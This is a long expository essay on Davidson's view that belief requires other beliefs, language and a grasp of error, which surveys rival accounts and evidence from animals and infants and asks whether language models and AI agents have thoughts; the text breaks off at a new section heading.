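# What a Thought About the World Requires: Language, Other Beliefs, Causal Contact, and Whether AI Systems Have Them

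## What a descriptive thought is, and which artificial systems are in question

A descriptive thought represents things as being a certain way, and so is true or false. The thought that the kettle is hot, for example, is true if the kettle is hot and false if it is cold. Philosophers disagree about what a creature or machine needs before it can have even one such thought. Donald Davidson held, in the posthumous collection *Problems of Rationality* (2004), that it needs many other beliefs, a language, and a history of interacting with objects and other speakers. Rival accounts drop or replace some of these requirements, and several allow that animals and infants that cannot speak can have thoughts.

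The dispute predates modern AI, but language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text, are new and awkward cases for it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey the resulting debates and trace many of them to unstated assumptions about meaning and mind. That would explain how informed people can study the same system and disagree about whether it believes anything.

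### Describing, evaluating and responding

A descriptive thought is a thought about how things stand, whether it concerns one kettle or kettles in general. The thought that the kettle is hot is descriptive, and touching the kettle would settle it. The thought "I ought to switch it off" is not descriptive, because it concerns what to do, and settling it takes some view of what matters, such as the tea or the electricity bill. Defining descriptive thoughts only as those that can be true or false would be risky, since some philosophers think that evaluations can be true or false as well. Davidson himself held that values are as objective as beliefs.

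Representing a fact also differs from merely responding to it, because a representation can be wrong. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools until it closes a switch and turns on the heating. The strip responds to cold, but saying that it represents the room as cold is a further claim. If a lamp warms the thermostat, the heating will stay off even in a freezing room. The strip is still bending with the temperature around it, as it always does. The householder will call this a mistake, but nothing in the metal makes the strip a gauge of the room rather than of the air beside the lamp.

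Millière and Buckner treat this capacity for error as what distinguishes a representation from a mere causal effect. Philosophers disagree about where the standard of correctness can come from. On many accounts, it can come from a designer's purpose or from a history of selection or learning, even if the system has no idea of the standard. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) says that a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as a goal, though he grants that these may not be beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense.

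Davidson required that the mistake be one from the creature's own point of view. In his view, an earthworm that eats poison has not mistaken it for food; the poison was simply a stimulus that made the worm eat. He warned that if telling things apart were enough for having concepts, tomato plants would have the concepts of day and night. He required instead a disposition to respond to things *as* members of a class, which involves judging that they belong to it, and so being able to judge wrongly. The tomato plant example gives good reason not to count every reliable response as a thought. It does not show that a thinker needs the idea of error, since a state could be correct or incorrect by a standard that its owner never considers. Much of the disagreement among the accounts is about whether a thinker must have the idea of error or only states that can be wrong.

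### Attitudes, content and truth conditions

Propositional attitudes, such as belief, hope and fear, are mental states directed at a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. The proposition gives the attitude its content, which is what the thinker believes, hopes or fears. Different attitudes can have the same content, as when Ann believes that the kettle is hot and Ben wants it to be hot. If the kettle is cold, Ann is wrong but Ben is only disappointed, which is why belief is the central case of descriptive thought. Beliefs also come in degrees, called credences. In an example from Chalmers, someone has a credence of 0.25 that it will rain today, which means they put the chance of rain at one in four.

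The truth conditions of a thought are the circumstances in which it would be true. A person can grasp them without knowing whether the thought is true. Davidson remarked that he understood what would make it true that it rained in Perth, Australia, on 1 May 1912, although he neither believed nor disbelieved that it had.

Two thoughts can apparently differ in content even when they attribute the same property to the same object. "The morning star" and "the evening star" are both names for the planet Venus. Suppose that Hammurabi, the king of Babylon used as an example in *Propositional attitude statements* (Taylor, 1998), never learned this. He has admired the morning star at dawn, but he has only seen the evening star through haze and thinks it is faint. Then "Hammurabi believes that the morning star is bright" is true and "Hammurabi believes that the evening star is bright" is false, although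 the two reports differ only in which name for Venus they contain. Making the same substitution in "The morning star is bright" leaves the sentence true, because Venus is bright under either name.

The German logician Gottlob Frege raised this puzzle in 1892, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* explains his answer using Superman and Clark Kent instead of the two stars. A name has a reference, the thing it stands for, and a sense, a way of presenting that thing. The truth of a belief report depends on the sense. The argument for this assumes that the believer is rational. If the names were interchangeable in belief reports, Hammurabi would be contradicting himself by believing both that Venus is bright and that it is not, when he simply doesn't know that both stars are Venus.

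Followers of Bertrand Russell reply that a name contributes only its bearer, so the two reports are either both true or both false, and they seem different for some other reason. One problem for Frege's account is that many people can believe that Bob Smith will solve a problem in physics without sharing any single way of thinking of Smith. Both sides still have to explain why Hammurabi will get up before dawn to see a bright star but won't go out at dusk to see one. A state that simply responds to Venus does not allow for that difference.

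### The conditions in dispute

Five proposed conditions on having descriptive thoughts recur in the debate, and Davidson defended them all:

- A thinker must have many other beliefs, because no belief has its content in isolation.
- It must have a language in which it can express its own thoughts and interpret those of others.
- It must have a grasp of error, that is, an understanding that what it takes to be so may not be so.
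- It must have been in causal contact with the world, because what a thought is about depends partly on what causes thoughts of that type.
- It must have dealt with other speakers, whose reactions to the same things give it something to check its own reactions against.

These claims are about what is necessary for thought. A necessary condition must be met, while a sufficient condition is enough by itself. Fuel is necessary for a petrol engine to run but not sufficient, since the engine also needs a spark. A single thinker without language would refute the claim that language is necessary. Something that meets a condition but plainly does not think would refute the claim that the condition is sufficient.

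Davidson presented two creatures interacting with each other and a shared object as necessary for thought, but certainly not sufficient. He took a grasp of objective truth to be both necessary and sufficient, but added that this was hardly progress, because explaining what it is to have the concept of objective truth is no easier than explaining thought. Human development can also mislead us about what thought requires. Children come to think among people who talk to them, which shows one route to thought but leaves open whether there are others.

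Whether a system thinks is a different question from whether it is conscious, meaning that it feels like something to be that system. A person still believes that Paris is the capital of France while asleep, so having a belief cannot consist in feeling something at the time. Chalmers calls such standing beliefs dispositional, in contrast to occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment. But the sleeper is conscious at other times, so the example does not prove that something that is never conscious could have beliefs. Millière and Buckner cite a survey in which 67% of US adults credited ChatGPT with some degree of consciousness, and they report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Both findings are about consciousness, so they do not settle whether such a model can represent a kettle as hot.

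Several everyday judgements about AI systems depend on the answer. Lying is usually understood to involve asserting what one believes to be false, so a chatbot without beliefs could produce falsehoods, even harmful ones, but could not lie. Most philosophers take knowledge to include belief. On that view, the same chatbot would store information without knowing any of it. Acting for a reason involves both belief and desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and hears that she will be at tonight's party. Anyone who knows both facts can predict that he will stay away. Chalmers wants to explain what AI systems do in the same way, partly for reasons of safety and fairness. For example, a system that believes lenders often refuse loans to some group is very different from one whose goal is for that group to be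 refused loans.

### How a language model works

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its weights. A program first cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. At the start the vector for "it" is the same in every context. The vectors then pass through many layers, and in each layer a mechanism that engineers call attention mixes into each token's vector some information from other tokens, with most weight on the relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner, the vector for "it" can take on information from "class" in this way. At the end the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one, given all the tokens so far:

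P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get a much higher probability than any other token. A program picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. Repeating this produces whole paragraphs.

Training sets the weights. In pretraining, developers run the network over a body of text and code, often trillions of words long, and compare each prediction with the token that comes next. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. It is about 0.7 if the probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty.

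The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further. They adjust its weights using sample prompts paired with good responses, and then using people's rankings of responses, to make helpful, honest and harmless answers more likely. Developers then train the most advanced models to write out intermediate steps, called a "reasoning trace", before the answer.

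Concluding that a language model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts tokens is what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Pretraining rewards good prediction, but researchers have to find out by experiment how the network makes good predictions, and later training also rewards things other than prediction. Inferring beliefs from fluent output requires equal caution, because a model can get an answer right for the wrong reason, for instance because the test question was in its training text.

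If a model has beliefs, Chalmers's scheme would put its dispositional beliefs in the weights and its occurrent ones in the activations, the temporary numbers the network computes while processing text. The weights ordinarily stay fixed during a conversation, so a user's earlier messages affect the next answer only because they are still part of the input.

### Five kinds of system

A model trained on text alone has an indirect link to kettles. Somebody touched a hot one and wrote about it, that writing went into the training text, and training on the text changed the model's weights.

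A chat model has the same training plus human feedback. The people who rank its answers can look at a kettle, or look up the boiling point of water, and prefer the correct answer, so facts outside the text have some influence on the weights. Philosophers disagree about whether feedback makes a difference in principle. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, finds the distinction hard to defend. If a text-trained model happened to need no adjustment, feedback would leave its weights unchanged. The distinction would then imply that two identical models, one with feedback and one without, differ in whether their words refer to anything. Anyone who thinks meaning depends on history will accept that result.

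Some models also take in images and sound. Software turns pictures and recordings into additional vectors, which the network processes together with the text. The model's state can then depend on a photograph of a particular steaming kettle, even if nobody has described the kettle in words. Many current assistants work this way, though a user still chooses the input.

A software agent can also make things happen. Millière and Buckner describe agents as modular systems that combine a language model with external tools, databases and other program parts. When the model's output includes a command, an ordinary program carries it out, for example by searching a database or running code, and returns the result as new input. If the command contains a misspelt file name, the model receives an error message. In pretraining, the model's predictions don't affect what text comes next, because that text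 is already written.

A robot has sensors and motors and moves among physical objects. Davidson imagined designing one to survive in hostile terrain, with the ability to handle objects, collect its own energy, defend itself and learn. He still denied that it had thoughts, because none of these abilities gives it the concept of a mistake. His robot contained no language model, but a robot today may contain one. Developers can use the same weights in a chat model, a software agent or a robot's controls. The sensors and tools belong to the larger system, so a conclusion about the robot does not necessarily apply to the weights alone.

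## Davidson's holism: why one belief needs many others

Holism about belief is the name for Davidson's claim that no belief has its content in isolation. He argued for it in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and again in "Rational Animals" (1982), which appeared in Bosnian as *Racionalne životinje*. The argument has four steps:

1. We tell beliefs apart by their content. Believing that the cat is in the oak differs from believing that it is in the maple because the two beliefs would be true in different circumstances.
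2. A belief gets its content from its place among other beliefs, which means what supports it, what follows from it and what it rules out.
3. A state with no other beliefs around it would therefore have no content, and so would not be a belief.
4. So nothing can have just one belief.

Davidson's argument depends mainly on the claim that a belief gets its content from its place among other beliefs. He also required causal contact with the world, but he thought that causes without other beliefs are not enough to give a belief its content. A philosopher who thinks that the right causes are enough will reject this claim, so Davidson needs cases in which a belief loses its content when the surrounding beliefs are removed.

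### Wondering whether a gun is loaded

One such case, from "Thought and Talk", is a person wondering whether a gun is loaded. She hasn't yet decided whether it is, but her wondering depends on other beliefs. She presumably believes that the thing in front of her is a gun, that guns fire bullets, that a loaded gun has a bullet in it, and that the gun will still exist when she looks away.

She could lack any one of the beliefs about what guns do and still wonder whether the gun is loaded. An actor who thinks guns fire only blanks can wonder this, and so can a child who thinks they fire small stones. But suppose she has no idea that guns fire anything, that they can hold anything, or that they are solid objects that last from one minute to the next. She may still frown at the gun in puzzlement, but nothing makes it true that she is wondering whether it is loaded rather than whether it is clean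 or whose it is.

Davidson accordingly thought that having one belief requires endless interlocking beliefs, but no particular set of them. Similarly, a committee of nine with a quorum of five can meet without any one of its members, but not with only four. Davidson never said how many beliefs are needed, and it is hard to see how he could have, since there is no obvious way to count them.

Davidson is less careful in a later essay. He grants that a horse can distinguish men from other animals but denies that it has our concept of a man. He says we would deny that concept to anyone who did not know that fathers are men or that every man has a father and a mother. This comes close to listing required beliefs, and at least one of them looks dispensable. A person who takes the Book of Genesis literally thinks that Adam had no parents, and nobody concludes that she lacks the concept of a man,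 so Davidson's holism is easier to defend without such a list.

### Malcolm's dog

The philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story to show that dogs think. A dog is chasing the neighbour's cat, which runs straight at an oak, swerves at the last moment and goes up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, so it rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would almost certainly be right.

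Davidson asks what exactly the dog is supposed to believe. The oak is the oldest tree in sight, and it may also be the tree the cat climbed last time. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Such questions have answers when they are about a person, as they did for Hammurabi, who had two names for Venus. Davidson finds it hard to make sense of them when they are about the dog, and so hard to say what would distinguish one of its supposed beliefs from another.

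A defender of the dog could say instead that the dog thinks, *of* that oak, that the cat went up it. This leaves open how the dog thinks of the oak. Davidson replies that the dog must still think of it in some way. If the dog thinks of it as a tree, it needs general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. None of these beliefs is individually required, but without many of this kind, he says, we have no reason to call the dog's belief a belief about a tree, let alone an oak. The dog would also need beliefs about cats, such as that they can climb, and about this cat, such as that it is still nearby. Most of these beliefs would have to be true.

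The dog could still have some beliefs. Perhaps it thinks of the oak only as a thing that cats can climb and dogs can't. Our word "oak" would be a poor match for that concept, but the concept could belong to a small network of beliefs, such as that cats run to such things when chased, stay up there for a while, and then come down. Holism implies that the dog can't have just one belief, but it leaves open how many it needs.

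Davidson's more serious worry is that, wherever we start, we soon reach beliefs that the dog would need but that we have no idea how to check. Malcolm could answer that crediting the dog with beliefs and desires explains its behaviour. Davidson agrees but denies that this shows the dog has them. Someone who knew no engineering might explain a heat-seeking missile's path by saying that it wanted to destroy the plane and believed it could do so by moving as it did. That person could be justified and still be wrong. Davidson admits that the comparison is imperfect, since a dog's behaviour is much more varied and we often have no better way to explain it. He also admits that the need for a network of beliefs suggests, but does not prove, that thought requires language. He relies on a further argument about the concept of belief to support that claim.

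### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

Much of Davidson's case for the pattern comes from asking how one person could find out what another thinks. He considers radical interpretation, the task of working out what a speaker means and believes with no dictionary, no bilingual helper and no prior knowledge of her mind. Lepore and Ludwig, in *Davidson*, trace the idea to the American philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine imagined a translator who pairs a stranger's sentences with his own when the same sensory stimulation prompts both. Davidson's interpreter matches sentences to events in the world, such as rain, and wants a theory of what the sentences mean rather than a translation manual.

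Her evidence is which sentences a speaker holds true, and when. Davidson assumes that she can detect this before she knows what the sentences mean. Suppose that Karl holds "Es regnet" true at noon, when it is raining near him, and stops holding it true at one o'clock, when the rain has stopped. After enough observations like these, she can try out a hypothesis:

"Es regnet" is true when spoken by x at t if and only if it is raining near x at t.

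Here x is a speaker and t is a time. The hypothesis has to include them because the same words can be true in Hamburg and false in Munich. The quoted words belong to Karl's language, and the rest is in the interpreter's language and gives the truth conditions.

Interpreting Karl is difficult because the sentences he holds true depend on both what his words mean and what he believes. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe this as a circle, since the interpreter needs to know what Karl believes to work out what he means, and vice versa. The observations fit the hypothesis that "Es regnet" means that it is raining and Karl is right about the weather. They fit equally well the hypothesis that the sentence means that it is dry and Karl is always wrong. On both hypotheses, he holds the sentence true exactly when it rains.

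Davidson's solution is to hold belief fixed and work out meaning from it. By the principle of charity, an interpreter must take a speaker to be largely consistent and largely right about the world. If Karl is mostly right about the weather outside his window, "Es regnet" means that it is raining. Amoretti and colleagues explain that Davidson regarded charity as part of what interpretation is, so an interpreter cannot choose to do without it.

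Lepore and Ludwig separate two principles that Davidson at first treated as one. The principle of correspondence requires the interpreter to assume that the speaker is responding to whatever she would respond to in his position. This allows for mistakes. If Karl says "Es regnet" when a garden sprinkler is wetting his window, the interpreter might well have made the same mistake from his chair, so she can attribute a false belief to him and keep her hypothesis that the sentence means it is raining. The principle of coherence requires her to interpret his beliefs, desires and actions as fitting together the way a rational person's would, as far as his behaviour allows.

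Coherence matters because an interpreter can learn very little from one sentence. In Davidson's example, she notices that a speaker who accepts "It rained in Spain and we all got wet" also accepts "It rained in Spain" and "We all got wet". If the pattern holds for any other two sentences, she has found the speaker's word for "and". Similarly, if anyone who accepts "John is taller than Sam" also accepts "Sam is shorter than John", and the same is true for any two names, she has found a logical link between "taller" and "shorter". For words further from observation, she looks at what the speaker counts as evidence. Nobody can point to a virus as they can to rain, but she can learn which symptoms and test results make Karl more confident that someone has one.

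So the interpreter identifies what Karl thinks partly from the links among the sentences he accepts. If a thought had no such links, she would have only its causes as evidence, and she could not tell from the rain alone whether he is thinking about rain, wet streets or falling drops. Davidson compares this to measurement, saying that we could no more give a meaning to an isolated sentence than a weight to an isolated object.

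Charity does not require anyone to be perfectly rational. In *Racionalne životinje*, Davidson allows that people hold unreasonable beliefs and act against their better judgement, but he regards these as failures within a largely rational mind. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, argues that even this requirement is too strong, because we can conceive of mental modules, specialised parts of a mind, that are too irrational for charity to accommodate. Whether this refutes Davidson depends on whether such a module has beliefs of its own. If it only disturbs the thinking of an otherwise sensible person, Davidson can accept it, since he explained self-deception by dividing the mind into partly independent groups of beliefs and desires. A highly irrational module that had beliefs and belonged to no larger rational mind would be a counterexample, but people who share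 Davidson's view will doubt that its states are beliefs.

### If every connection counts

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore made the best-known case against holism in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). They worried mainly that holism makes the content of beliefs unstable. If every connection between beliefs affects their content, then two people who differ on one belief have no beliefs in common.

Suppose Ann and Ben agree about everything except whether oaks can live for a thousand years. Ann thinks they can, and Ben thinks they can't. Both see the cat climb the oak. Ann can conclude that the cat is in something that might live for a thousand years, and Ben can't. If every inference a belief supports helps determine its content, their beliefs that the cat is in the oak have different contents. The difference then spreads, because their beliefs about the cat are linked to their beliefs about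 the oak, and their beliefs about mice are linked to their beliefs about cats. In the end they share no beliefs, not even about arithmetic if those beliefs are linked to the rest.

This is hard to accept, because it implies that Ann and Ben could not disagree about how long oaks live. To disagree, Ben has to deny the same claim that Ann asserts. It also implies that Ben could not change his mind. If he read a book about trees and came to agree with Ann, the content of all his beliefs would change at once, so the claim he now accepts would not be the one he used to reject.

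One reply is that Ann and Ben need only have similar beliefs. Ben infers almost everything that Ann infers from the cat's being in the oak, and this may be enough for conversation and for predicting what each will do. Fodor and Lepore object that we normally judge similarity by counting what two things have in common. For Ann's and Ben's beliefs about the oak to have most of their connections in common, both must connect to the same further beliefs, such as the belief that oaks have leaves. But if every connection counts, Ann and Ben don't share that belief either. A holist could instead compare the overall shape of the two networks of beliefs, or the events in the world that prompt the beliefs. Comparing causes seems more promising, though it means that a belief's content no longer depends only on its connections to other beliefs.

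Michael Devitt, in *Coming to Our Senses* (1996), defended localism, the view that only a few connections affect a belief's content. Perhaps believing that oaks are trees matters to having thoughts about oaks, but believing that they live for a thousand years does not. Ann and Ben can then share nearly all their beliefs. But a localist has to say which connections matter. The traditional answer relied on a distinction between sentences that are true by meaning alone, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", and sentences that are true because of the facts, such as "There are more bachelors in New York than in Montana". Quine rejected this distinction, and many philosophers followed him. Devitt replied that a localist does not need it. We ascribe beliefs to explain behaviour and to learn about the world, and the connections that matter are those a belief needs to serve these purposes. This answer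 is reasonable, but it only gives us a way to look for those connections and does not yet identify them.

Holists can make a similar move. Malpas, in *Davidson's Holism*, points out that Akeel Bilgrami's *Belief and Meaning* combines holism with a form of localism. For Bilgrami, we explain a particular action by citing only a few of the person's beliefs. If Ann and Ben both fetch a ladder to rescue the cat, the explanation need not mention their beliefs about how long oaks live, so for that purpose they believe the same thing.

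Davidson's own best reply is that he never claimed that every connection counts. Two claims about what it takes to believe something are easy to confuse:

- There are certain other beliefs that everyone must have in order to have this one.
- Everyone who has this belief must have many others, but not necessarily the same others.

Davidson claimed that having one belief requires having many others, but he did not claim that everyone must have the same ones. He wrote that some degree of holism goes with having concepts, and he denied that it prevents two people from having the same concept. According to Malpas, Davidson once described his holism as "mainly a logical constraint".

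In *Racionalne životinje*, Davidson says that a thought cannot move to another place in the network of thoughts without becoming a different thought. That seems to count against this reading, because it sounds like the view that Fodor and Lepore attacked. But he is talking about logical relations, and Ann's belief about the cat has the same logical relations as Ben's. If the cat is in the oak, then something is in the oak, whatever either of them thinks about the lifespan of oaks. Ann draws an extra conclusion because she has an extra premise. On this reading, her belief about the cat has the same place in the network as Ben's.

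The comparison with weight also helps Davidson here, because it suggests how content can depend on a pattern of beliefs without changing whenever the pattern does. An object has a weight only in comparison with other objects, but adding a stone to the table does not change how much the others weigh.

Davidson also has an account of disagreement that turns the objection into support for his view. Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that Davidson thought we can identify a disagreement only against a background of massive agreement. We can tell that Ann and Ben disagree about oaks because they agree about which trees are oaks, where they grow and what their leaves look like. If Ben thought that oaks were small and grey and lived in the sea, we would suspect that he was using the word "oak" for something else.

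The instability objection therefore defeats the view that every connection affects content, but not Davidson's weaker holism. Fodor and Lepore can still ask what makes Ann's belief and Ben's the same, if not some shared set of connections. Davidson's answer is that an interpreter uses her own sentences to keep track of what others think, much as we use numbers to keep track of weights, and two people share a belief if the best overall interpretation matches their beliefs with the same sentence of hers. Sometimes two interpretations will do equally well, and according to Ellis, Davidson held that in such cases there is no further fact about which is correct. Anyone who thinks there is always a definite fact about what a person believes will find this hard to accept.

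### What interpreters must assume and what belief is

Charity is a method for interpreters, and it is not obvious why it should also reveal what belief is. A detective with only one witness has to assume that the witness is mostly honest to learn anything from the testimony, but her need to assume this does not make it true. Similarly, interpreters may have to assume a large and mostly true pattern of beliefs only because they have so little evidence.

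People don't normally interpret each other in this way either. In 1973 Davidson wrote that all understanding of another person's speech involves radical interpretation, but Ellis notes that he later gave up this claim. When Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky complained that real linguists and children don't do this, Davidson agreed. He said he wanted to know what about our thoughts makes them intelligible to others.

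To get from interpreters to believers, he needs an argument like this:

- An interpreter can find out what someone believes only by finding a large, mostly true and mostly consistent pattern of beliefs.
- If something has beliefs, an interpreter could find out what they are, given good enough conditions.
- So anything that has beliefs has such a pattern.

This argument is valid, and the claim that beliefs are always discoverable connects the method to the nature of belief. In *Racionalne životinje*, Davidson openly presents this claim as an assumption. He denies that it reduces thought to behaviour, or that anyone could spell out exactly what evidence would establish a given thought. Lepore and Ludwig identify a closely related assumption as fundamental to his philosophy, namely that the radical interpreter's standpoint is the basic one for understanding what belief and meaning are. If it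 is, what she has to assume about speakers is part of what it is to be a speaker, and not just a result of her limited evidence.

Ellis argues that Davidson never properly supports this starting point, and that the little support he offers already relies on appeals to interpretation. Ellis does not conclude that the starting point is false. But on a more traditional view, beliefs are internal states, and a person either has a given belief or does not, whether or not anyone could discover it. A philosopher who starts from that view has no reason to base an account of belief on what interpreters need.

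The best support for Davidson probably comes from language. He points out that we learn what words mean from people who already use them. If children can learn meanings by observing what speakers do, those meanings must be discoverable from what speakers do. This is a good argument about words, but it is much weaker for beliefs that nobody has put into words, and weaker still for the beliefs of an animal that has no words, because nobody has to learn those beliefs from anyone.

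Someone who doubts that beliefs are always discoverable can still accept holism because of the gun example. Taking away the person's other beliefs deprived an observer of evidence, but it also meant that her wondering was no longer about anything. Malcolm's dog is a harder case for Davidson. He objected that we have no idea how to tell whether the dog has the beliefs about trees that it would need, but if some beliefs are undiscoverable, the dog may have them anyway.

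## Davidson's case that thought requires language, and the evidence from animals, infants and aphasia

Davidson's main argument that thought requires language is about the concept of belief, which is the grasp that someone, oneself included, can take something to be so when it is not. The argument is short:

1. A creature that has beliefs must have the concept of belief.
2. A creature that has the concept of belief must have a language.
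3. So a creature that has beliefs must have a language.

Davidson thought that hoping, fearing and intending all depend on believing, so his conclusion applies to them too. If he is right, a dog waiting by the door with its lead in its mouth is not hoping for a walk. He put the word "argument" in quotation marks and warned that critics could challenge his reasoning at several points.

For Davidson, having a language means interpreting other speakers as well as expressing thoughts, so a parrot that says "Hello" whenever the door opens does not have one. He held that only a creature with a language can have thoughts, but not that thinking is silent talking or that we can think only what we can say. A cook may notice that the soup tastes slightly different from last week's and have no words for the difference. On his view, she can have this thought because she is a speaker. He happened to believe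 that only human beings have a language in his sense, and he gave at least ten talks titled "Why Animals Can't Think", but he saw no reason to be less kind to creatures without thoughts.

Malcolm allowed that his dog could think that the cat was up the oak, but held that only a creature with language could be aware of thinking so. Davidson replied that a dog with no idea of what a thought is could not even think that the cat was up the oak.

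### The missing coin

Davidson used surprise to argue that believers need the concept of belief. Suppose a man believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, and is surprised to find no coin. He could not be surprised unless he had expected a coin. Surprise differs in this way from being startled, since a slamming door can startle a baby who had no expectations about the door.

To be surprised, Davidson says, the man must notice the contrast between what he used to think and what he thinks now, and so come to believe that his earlier belief was false. It isn't enough that he stops believing the coin is in his pocket, because that would also happen if he forgot about it. The belief that his earlier belief was false is a belief about a belief, so he needs the concept of belief. He also needs some idea of objective truth, because he recognises that what was in his pocket did not depend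 on what he thought was there.

Davidson extends the example to every believer by claiming that nobody could have the general stock of beliefs that any belief requires without being open to surprises of this kind. His claim does not require thinkers to reflect on their beliefs constantly. The man may hold his belief about the coin all morning while thinking only about trains, as long as he is capable of realising that he was wrong.

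This claim needs more support than it gets. Anyone with beliefs can be wrong, and can presumably change her mind when she sees how things are. It doesn't follow that she can also think of her old belief as false. The 2025 paper *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* gives the example of someone who seems to remember that there are tomatoes in the pantry, goes to look and finds none. She now believes, with good reason, that there are none, but she has only had to think about tomatoes, not about her evidence or its strength. If a creature could do this without ever reflecting on its beliefs, it would have false beliefs and correct them without having the concept of a false belief.

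Davidson could reply that the woman in the pantry is an adult who could reflect on her mistake if asked. That is true, so the example does not prove that a creature incapable of reflection could have beliefs. But he would have to explain why her ability to reflect matters to her thoughts about tomatoes. His earthworm example suggests that a creature with no grasp of error only reacts to things and never judges them. But the woman does more than react, because she had a view about the pantry before she opened the door and gave it up because of what she saw. The coin example can't show that giving up a view in this way requires a grasp of error, because the man in it already has one.

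### From the concept of belief to language

A thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Weiss challenges the claim that the concept of belief requires language. Arthur, a superdog from another planet, hatches alone on Earth. He has no language and has never met another creature, and people watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of shiny metal and tries to hammer it flat, but it won't give. He tries again, more slowly, and fails again. He paces about, then sits staring straight ahead for fifteen minutes. Suddenly he leaps up, piles wood on the fire, reheats the metal and hammers it flat, then cooks himself a meal.

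Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson complained that Weiss's vocabulary begged the question, but he agreed that if Arthur was surprised, then Arthur had beliefs and reflective thoughts. Since Arthur has no language, Davidson has to deny that Arthur was really surprised. Nothing in Arthur's behaviour supports that denial, so Davidson needs a separate reason to think that the concept of belief depends on language.

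Conversation shows a grasp of error. If two people disagree about whether the bakery is open, they must have the same bakery and the same claim in mind, and each must understand that saying the bakery is open does not make it so. Anyone who can communicate in this way has the idea of a shared world that people can be right or wrong about. Telling things apart does not show a grasp of error, as the tomato plants illustrated, and Davidson thought learning to find more food does not show it either.

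That makes language sufficient for the concept of belief, but the argument requires it to be necessary. Davidson acknowledged that he still had to show that communication is the only way to acquire the contrast between belief and truth, and wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this." He added that he had no idea how else anyone could acquire it. Instead of a proof, he offered an analogy with triangulation, in which two creatures get the idea of an objective world from their responses to each other and to a common object. His inability to think of another way is weak evidence that there isn't one, and a single creature that came to understand error without language would refute his claim.

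Because of admissions like this one, Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads Davidson as a sceptic who held only that we can never confirm that a creature without language thinks. That view would be easier to defend, since it could be true even if Arthur was thinking. But Davidson's stated thesis is that a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language. He seems to have believed this stronger claim while knowing that he had not proved it.

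### How much the concept of belief involves

The argument works only if "the concept of belief" means the same thing each time it appears. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, argues that no single meaning makes all the premises true. She considers three:

- A robust concept of belief is one that enables its owner to pass a false-belief test, which psychologists use to find out whether someone understands that another person can be wrong.
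- An intermediate concept enables its owner to attribute states that represent the world to itself and others, even if it would fail a false-belief test.
- A deflationary concept is just an understanding that the world may differ from how one takes it to be.

In a typical false-belief test, a child watches a puppet put some chocolate in a drawer and leave. Someone moves the chocolate to a cupboard, and the experimenter asks where the puppet will look for it. Most children younger than about four choose the cupboard, where the chocolate is now. Yet children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and few people would doubt that they mean it. If the concept of belief is the robust one that this test measures, these children have beliefs without having the concept, so believers do not need it.

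Some psychologists reply that the standard test is too hard because it also requires the child to follow a story in words and resist pointing at the chocolate. They have designed tests without words, and infants seem to pass them. If infants who can't yet talk have the robust concept, the concept does not require language. Roskies concludes that Davidson's argument fails whichever psychologists are right.

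She thinks it fails on the deflationary reading too, because infants and monkeys can be surprised. She finds the evidence less clear on the intermediate reading. In her view the argument equivocates, and seems convincing because readers have a weak concept in mind when they agree that believers need it and a strong one when they agree that it takes language.

Roskies recognises that Davidson can reject the robust reading, since nothing he wrote commits him to it. A three-year-old who fails the puppet test may still say "I thought it was a dog!" when a goat comes round the corner, and this is the kind of realisation the coin example describes. Davidson's case therefore depends on whether infants and animals can realise they were wrong, or only behave as if they did.

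### What infants expect

Infants look longer at things they did not expect, so psychologists use looking time to find out what they expected. Roskies describes an experiment by Karen Wynn with infants as young as five months. Wynn showed them a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if they saw only one toy than if they saw two. Other researchers have found similar effects in monkeys, which never learn to talk, so the effect can't depend on an undeveloped capacity for language.

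Roskies thinks the infants are surprised in Davidson's sense. They may form an image of what is behind the screen, compare it with what they see, and trust their eyes over the image. She thinks infants who do this grasp the difference between belief and reality.

A supermarket self-checkout does something similar. It calculates what the shopping should weigh, compares the result with the reading on the scale, and stops if the two differ. The scale reading always overrides the calculation, but nobody supposes that the checkout realises it was wrong. Infants are more sophisticated than checkouts, but the grasp of error that Davidson had in mind must still involve more than comparing an expectation with the facts and going by the facts.

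The looking times still count against Davidson in another way. If an infant expects two toys and finds one, it is natural to say she believed there were two, whether or not she can think about her own beliefs. Davidson would have to deny that her expectation was a belief, and he could not argue that she failed to respond when it turned out to be false, because she looked longer.

### Keeping track of what others know

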